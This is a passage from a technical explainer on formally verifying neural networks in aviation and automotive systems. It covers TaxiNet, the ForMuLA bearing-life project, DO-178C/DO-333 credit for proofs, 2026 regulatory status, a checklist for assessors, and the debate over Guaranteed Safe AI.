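A similar table covers the distance from the centreline. The model checker PRISM combines both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The size of the network does not affect the analysis, since the model uses only its error rates. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

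In this model, a violation can occur after two decisions. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Because the network often reports "left" by mistake, the controller turns right with a probability of 27%. This leaves the aircraft right of the centreline and pointing right. The next estimates then have a 3.7% chance of being wrong in a way that makes the controller turn right again, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1%. The model is too coarse to predict how a real aircraft would behave, but a developer could use such figures to compare designs.

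Păsăreanu and colleagues compared TaxiNet with a version that has a runtime monitor. The monitor checks the network for internal patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If it finds one, it rejects the image and the system takes another. After too many rejections in a row, the system stops or enters a safe mode. The monitor accepted 82% of the images, and the network identified the direction correctly in 76% of these, instead of 70%. In the two-decision example, the monitor reduces the probability of a violation from 1% to 0.4%.

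These calculations assume that each image is an independent draw from the same conditions as the test images. The results of Fremont and colleagues make this doubtful, because a shadow or a crossing runway can spoil many images in a row. If whatever caused the first wrong turn always caused a second, the probability of a violation after two decisions would be up to 27%, rather than 1%. The same problem applies to the monitor. The published model allows ten attempts, and the probability that the monitor rejects all ten is about three in 100 million if the rejections are independent, but it could be far higher in bad light.

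The error rates are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals, but the calculation took too long to go beyond four steps. The intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the test images, although such errors may be possible. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network never mistakes left of the centreline for right or the reverse, but their table contains four images of each mistake.

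A later study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), adds a safety monitor to a similar probability model of TaxiNet. The monitor tracks the network's successive estimates, so it can respond to a sequence of them and not just to one bad image. Earlier, in 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues had replaced the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative network, as in the braking studies described earlier. Their controller is now a VNN-COMP benchmark with four inputs: position, heading and two numbers that vary the image. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 60 of its queries and reported 59 as proved, though the proofs cover only generated images.

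### ForMuLA: how long a bearing will last

EASA, the European aviation regulator, and the avionics company Collins Aerospace chose an easier function for their joint project ForMuLA, which ended with a report in April 2023. The report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground to decide when to replace a bearing, so an error does not immediately endanger a flight.

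The network takes a series of sensor readings from a period of time. Nobody has a formula for the exact remaining life, but engineers know how a sensible estimate should behave. Collins turned this knowledge into three types of property for VNN-COMP, which Kaulen and colleagues describe:

| What engineers expect | Property that a verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Errors in a few readings should not change the estimate too much | **Robustness:** if 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate stays within a set limit |
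| More wear should not mean a longer life | **Monotonicity:** if readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, the estimate moves only in the permitted direction |
| The estimate should suit the bearing's condition | **If-then:** if the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range |

The competition used three versions of the network, with 400 to 800 inputs and up to 262,000 parameters. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 queries, of which 39 were true and 23 false. A false property is not always a defect here either, because if 16 readings really change by 40%, the bearing may be failing and the estimate should change.

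The robustness and monotonicity proofs apply only around particular recorded series of readings, so a proof for one bearing on one day does not cover another bearing. Only the if-then properties apply without a recorded series as a starting point.

EASA concludes that formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which are objectives in its guidance. These terms have special meanings in aviation. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk about the project and related work, Cofer (2023) uses "stability" for small changes around training examples, known in network verification as local robustness. He uses "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). A proof of local robustness therefore does not by itself establish robustness in the aviation sense.

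Besides formal methods, ForMuLA used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. EASA says that the tools need further development to handle larger networks and more inputs, and that the report does not recommend any particular tool. The project is good evidence that a regulator takes such proofs seriously, but much weaker evidence about functions that control an aircraft, because the function it studied only advises people on the ground.

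### Bounding the error region by region

A proof that covers only the inputs near individual examples leaves gaps between them. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method that Collins has since developed to close these gaps for networks with few inputs. The method divides the whole input space into regions. For each region, a verifier tries to prove that the network's error is below a limit at every point. If the verifier can't prove this, the engineer obtains more data in that region, divides the region into smaller ones and tries again.

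Suppose a network estimates the fuel in a tank from the aircraft's tilt, and its error must stay below 4 kg. All the figures in this example are invented, and it shows only one way in which such a proof could work. The engineer has a slow but trusted calculation, and knows that its result changes by at most 2 kg per degree:

1. The first region covers tilts of 10 to 12 degrees. At 11 degrees the trusted result is 500 kg, so it lies between 498 and 502 kg throughout the region.
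2. A verifier proves that the network's output stays between 497 and 503 kg. The error could therefore be as large as 5 kg, which is too much.
3. The engineer splits the region in two and runs the trusted calculation at 10.5 degrees, which gives 499.5 kg. Between 10 and 11 degrees, the trusted result must then lie between 498.5 and 500.5 kg.
4. The verifier proves that the network's output stays between 497.5 and 501 kg for these tilts. The error is now at most 3 kg, so this half passes. The other half needs its own check.

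If every region passes, the engineer has a limit on the error for every permitted input, whereas testing measures the error only on the test examples. Clavière reports that Collins has verified a network for an avionics function this way.

The method depends on the network having few inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives an ACAS Xu network 100,000 regions, which a computer can check. The smallest bearing network would have 10⁴⁰⁰ regions. TaxiNet's images contain 216,000 values each, so dividing them this way is infeasible.

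For the ACAS Xu networks, such a proof would be stronger than a proof of the ten properties, because it would limit how far the networks can depart from the table on any input. It would still not show that following the table avoids collisions.

### Learned functions in the air

Collins and Boeing have also worked on a collision-avoidance network that plans a new route. Cofer reports that researchers used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing network of this kind. They found that the network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction and closer than 2,750 metres. But it did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

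Cofer describes a demonstration with a Boeing test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. A runtime monitor predicted where both aircraft would go and chose between the proposals, so the system did not depend on the network being right. This is a form of the Simplex architecture. The team also tested it with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm to avoid. Cofer gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows how the parts fit together but not how reliably they work.

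None of the projects in this section reports that an authority has approved a learned function for flight, so they do not show how much a formal proof would count in such a decision. In a 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov says he expects formal methods to play a large role. He describes the industry's main standard for certifying learned functions as still in development.

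### What the successes have in common

The strongest results are for networks with a handful of numerical inputs, a narrow task and a trusted function to compare them with. With so few inputs, a verifier can cover the whole input range. Engineers can write down most of what the network must do because its task is narrow. If an output is surprising, they can compare it with the trusted function to determine whether it is wrong.

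Cofer proposes that aviation start with such functions. He thinks a simple network could be used even where failure would be catastrophic, provided it has a few well-defined sensor inputs with known limits and developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He explicitly excludes image inputs.

However, Cofer points out that engineers do not strictly need a network for many of these functions. They already have a working table or program, and the network only saves memory or computing time. Neural networks have the clearest advantage over conventional software in camera-based tasks, but these tasks have many inputs and no trusted function exists for them. The evidence from aerospace is therefore encouraging for compressing a table, but much less so for landing an aircraft by camera or stopping a car for a pedestrian.

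## Judging whether the evidence is enough

The person who assesses a learned component usually did not build it. She may work for a regulator, an independent laboratory or another department of the developer's company. She receives requirements, proofs, test results and monitoring plans, and must decide whether they justify letting the system operate.

Developers often arrange this material in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the braking car, a claim that it rarely hits pedestrians on dry urban roads would rest on narrower claims about the detector, the controller and the brakes, and each of these would rest on evidence. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such a case, has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence, so an assessor can challenge a step in the reasoning even when all the evidence under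 it is correct.

### Credit for proofs under DO-178C and DO-333

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D. The objectives on low-level requirements are the main obstacle for a trained network. These requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Engineers normally derive them from higher-level requirements and explain each step. For learned components, "those links are broken", according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024).

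A network can meet the objectives on code traceability and coverage too easily, so an assessor who only ticks off objectives would accept evidence that shows almost nothing about what the network detects.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The proof method must be sound, and developers must justify every assumption. They must also show that the formal statement is at least as strict as the English requirement it represents. They still need to run some tests on the real hardware.

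If developers also want a proof to replace measuring code coverage, they must show that the requirements are complete, meaning that every input condition has a required output and every output has stated conditions under which it should occur. This is close to Jaffe and Leveson's two-way implication. The ten ACAS Xu properties would fail this test because they leave many encounters without any required advice. The Collins Aerospace method that bounds a network's error region by region is more likely to pass, since a trusted function supplies a required output for every input.

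DO-333 was meant for programs that people write, so a developer who wants certification credit for a proof about a neural network has to negotiate it with the regulator.

### Aviation rules in December 2026

No final aviation rule for learned components is in force yet. The European regulator, EASA, published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The public could comment until March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

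EASA also issues technical guidance in a concept paper. It released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

The industry's joint standard is late. EUROCAE, a European standards body, will publish it as ED-324, and its American partner, SAE International, will publish it as ARP6983. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a planned publication date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Until the standard is published,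 a supplier can only comply with a draft of ED-324, and the assessor should ask which draft the supplier used.

The draft of the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It goes no higher than level C, which excludes any function whose failure could be expected to kill people.

The FAA has no general rule either. It agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance and records the result in an issue paper. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe an issue paper for a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted the network's design and operational design domain (ODD), its training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved the issue paper,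 which sets out how the network can comply. This is a precedent only for advice that a pilot can ignore.

The FAA also planned papers on typical uses of machine learning for early 2026. In late September, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a US project that ended in 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

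### Where EASA and the FAA differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA starts with standards and the FAA starts with applications. For an assessor, the bigger difference is the evidence each regulator wants.

EASA's guidance covers the whole learning process. Developers must document how they collected and checked the data, trace each version of the model back to its raw data, and give a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Under the guidance, the operational design domain (ODD) determines which data to collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA does not specify the tools or methods for meeting its objectives.

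The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on development and pays too little attention to the finished model. It expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

| Characteristic | Question for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its reports match the labels? |
| Behaviour | What does it report inside and outside the ODD? |
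| Expected error | How often will it be wrong in use? |
| Confidence | How certain is that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the report change if the image changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid inputs? |

A network verifier can contribute most directly to sensitivity. The FAA's definition of behaviour calls the output "intended" for inputs inside the ODD and "unintended" for inputs outside it, so a detector that misses a child in ordinary daylight shows intended behaviour with an error. An assessor who looks for such misses under "unintended behaviour" won't find them.

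Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. A team can follow a careful process and still produce a poor detector, and a finished detector can perform well on average but poorly for children.

The FAA and NASA are also studying a framework called Overarching Properties, which could replace the usual objectives with an argument that the system has three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the system does what the specification requires. Innocuity means that any part of the system the specification doesn't require causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary code, an engineer can find and remove a function that no requirement calls for, but nobody can sort a network's weights into those that serve a requirement and those that don't.

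Both regulators are starting with less critical functions, and EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B initially. Both treat formal methods as promising but don't require them, and the FAA plans to study how effective they are. The FAA roadmap also includes a good question: if a backup controller can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main controller? The braking car needs a separate main controller because its backup only brakes. A developer should be able to give an equally clear answer and show how often the backup takes over.

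In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Until the two agencies agree on a common process, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same neural network.

### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Car makers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A detector that misses a child in a dark coat may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 (2022), "Safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products. Koopman, who studied safe following distances,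 led its development.

| Document | Requirements | Operating conditions | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find gaps in the specification and limits in performance, and the conditions that turn them into hazards | Sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous | Allowed as evidence, not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data from those of the vehicle | Define the inputs and show that the data represent them | Allowed as evidence, not required |
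| UL 4600 | Argue in a safety case that the product is acceptably safe | Define the ODD and what happens when the vehicle leaves it | Left to the developer, who must justify the choice |

Under ISO 21448, developers must reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. Proofs help little here, because engineers cannot write a query about a scenario that nobody has thought of. They have to look for such scenarios through varied tests and in road data.

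UL 4600 extends the safety case into operation by having developers choose indicators that show when a claim in the case has become false. Suppose the case for the braking car claims that the detector fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, and the first 1,000 recorded encounters include five failures. The claim is then almost certainly false, even if the car has hit nobody.

Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* that all three documents depend on the same chain of hazards, requirements, measures and traceable evidence. None of them sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, so developers must propose a limit and assessors must judge it.

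### A review in six questions

An assessor can check formal evidence about a network in this order:

1. **Is each property traced to a hazard?** Follow the links from the hazard through the vehicle's requirement to the query, and note where a proxy replaces the real requirement.
2. **Do the input bounds cover the ODD?** Compare them in physical units where possible. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should *not* be used for.
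3. **How many queries did the verifier prove, refute or fail to settle?** Ask for all three numbers, for each type of situation, and for the rule that selected the queries.
4. **Is the deployed network the one that was verified?** Compare the files, and include any rescaling of inputs and any compression of the weights.
5. **Are the tools trustworthy?** Find out which version and settings produced each proof, and whether a separate program checked it.
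6. **What happens after retraining?** Look for a written plan that specifies which proofs and tests the developers will repeat.

Assessors can save work by checking whether a property is connected to a hazard before they examine the verifier. If there is no connection, even a flawless proof of the property does not help.

### What "98% of robustness queries proved" means for pedestrians

Suppose a supplier of the braking car's detector says it used a verifier to check 1,000 images of pedestrians. The check was whether the detector still finds each person after every pixel value changes by up to 1/255, and the supplier claims the verifier proved this for 980 of the images. These figures are invented.

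The hazard is that the car hits someone. The requirement derived from this hazard is that, in at least 99.99% of encounters, the detector reports the pedestrian in at least one of three frames, starting when she is 24.9 metres away. The robustness property concerns a single frame at any distance, so proving it for a pedestrian 60 metres away does not help if the detector misses her at 24.9 metres.

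The input bounds cover only tiny regions around 1,000 images, a negligible part of the operational design domain (ODD). The supplier may also have left out images in which the detector misses the pedestrian, because these violate the property before any pixel changes. If it left out 100 such images, the verifier proved robustness for 980 of 1,100 images, or 89%, rather than 98% of the original 1,000.

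If the verifier refuted the other 20 queries, the supplier has 20 examples in which an invisible change makes the network miss a pedestrian. If the queries timed out, nobody knows whether such examples exist. VnVSpec, the software that Arief and colleagues developed, treats a requirement as inconclusive by default when some of its evidence is inconclusive and none is negative, so 980 proofs and 20 timeouts are not a pass. This rule may be too strict for a large project, but it prevents inconclusive results from being counted as positive.

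The percentage also doesn't show which images the unproved queries involve. If 40 of the images show children and all 20 unproved queries are among them, half of the images of children have no proof. The supplier could also raise the percentage to 99% by adding 1,000 queries that are easy to prove, without changing the detector.

Suppose the assessor then learns that the supplier verified a network with 32-bit weights, while the car's computer runs a compressed version with 8-bit weights. The proofs do not apply to the compressed version unless someone also proves a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. Equal accuracy on a test set would not be enough, because the proofs cover images outside the test set.

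False proofs could reduce the 980 further. Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, developers must qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for its task. If a small program checks a certificate for each proof, the assessor can concentrate on that program instead of the whole verifier.

Retraining the detector invalidates every proof. The FAA expects each new version of a learned component to go through safety assurance again. Repeating 1,000 queries at 100 seconds each takes about 28 hours on one machine. Repeating the road or simulator tests is likely to take much longer.

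If every answer is favourable, the images are a random sample of frames taken at the critical distance, none are missing, and the network, the tools and the retraining plan are all sound. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the detector finds the pedestrian in at least about 97% of such frames, but it may miss her in the other 3%. If those misses are independent, the detector misses her in all three frames in about one encounter in 37,000, which meets the requirement. If they are fully correlated, it misses her in all three frames in one encounter in 33, which is 300 times the permitted rate.

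The claim could be true of either detector. Running the detector on the same 1,000 images would have given nearly the same information about missed pedestrians, since the proofs add only that tiny pixel changes do not change the detector's output.

The assessor should instead ask for roughly 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, the number needed to support the 99.99% requirement. A proof that the controller stops in time whenever the detector's error stays within the limits set by its contract would then connect this test result to the hazard.

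### Can proof underpin AI safety in general?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a pedestrian detector. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that others can check. In the notation used for the braking car, D, S ⊨ R, the world model is D, the AI system is S and the safety specification is R.

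Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give strong assurance, because a capable system may meet situations that no test included. They propose using a verifier, which could prove that the probability of harm stays below some limit rather than that harm is impossible. They also describe weaker and stronger versions of each part of their framework.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that advances in AI will solve these problems in time.

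The small racing car that crashed while running verified networks supports his concern on a small scale. Writing specifications is also a problem, because "harm to people" is much harder to define than "pedestrian".

Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee always depends on a model, and that a useful model need not describe the world completely. It can be coarse if it accounts for its own uncertainty and is conservative. Engineers, for example, design bridges for heavier loads than they expect.

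The highway theorem shows that this can work, since its model limits how hard the car ahead can brake without predicting when it will. But caution reduces performance. A car that always kept the 727-metre gap from Koopman and colleagues' worst case would be safe but of little use in traffic.

The dispute therefore depends on whether someone can write a model for a given task that is conservative enough to be true and still lets the system do its job. Engineers have such a model for keeping a distance on a highway. They have one for stopping before a pedestrian only if they can measure how often and how badly the detector fails. Nobody has published one for a general-purpose AI system that advises millions of people. A model that included every possible effect of that advice would rule out nearly all of it.

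Supporters also hope that AI systems will write the models, specifications and proofs. This hope is most convincing for the proofs, because a simple program can check a proof certificate whoever produced it. No program can check in the same way whether a model matches the world or whether a specification captures what people want.
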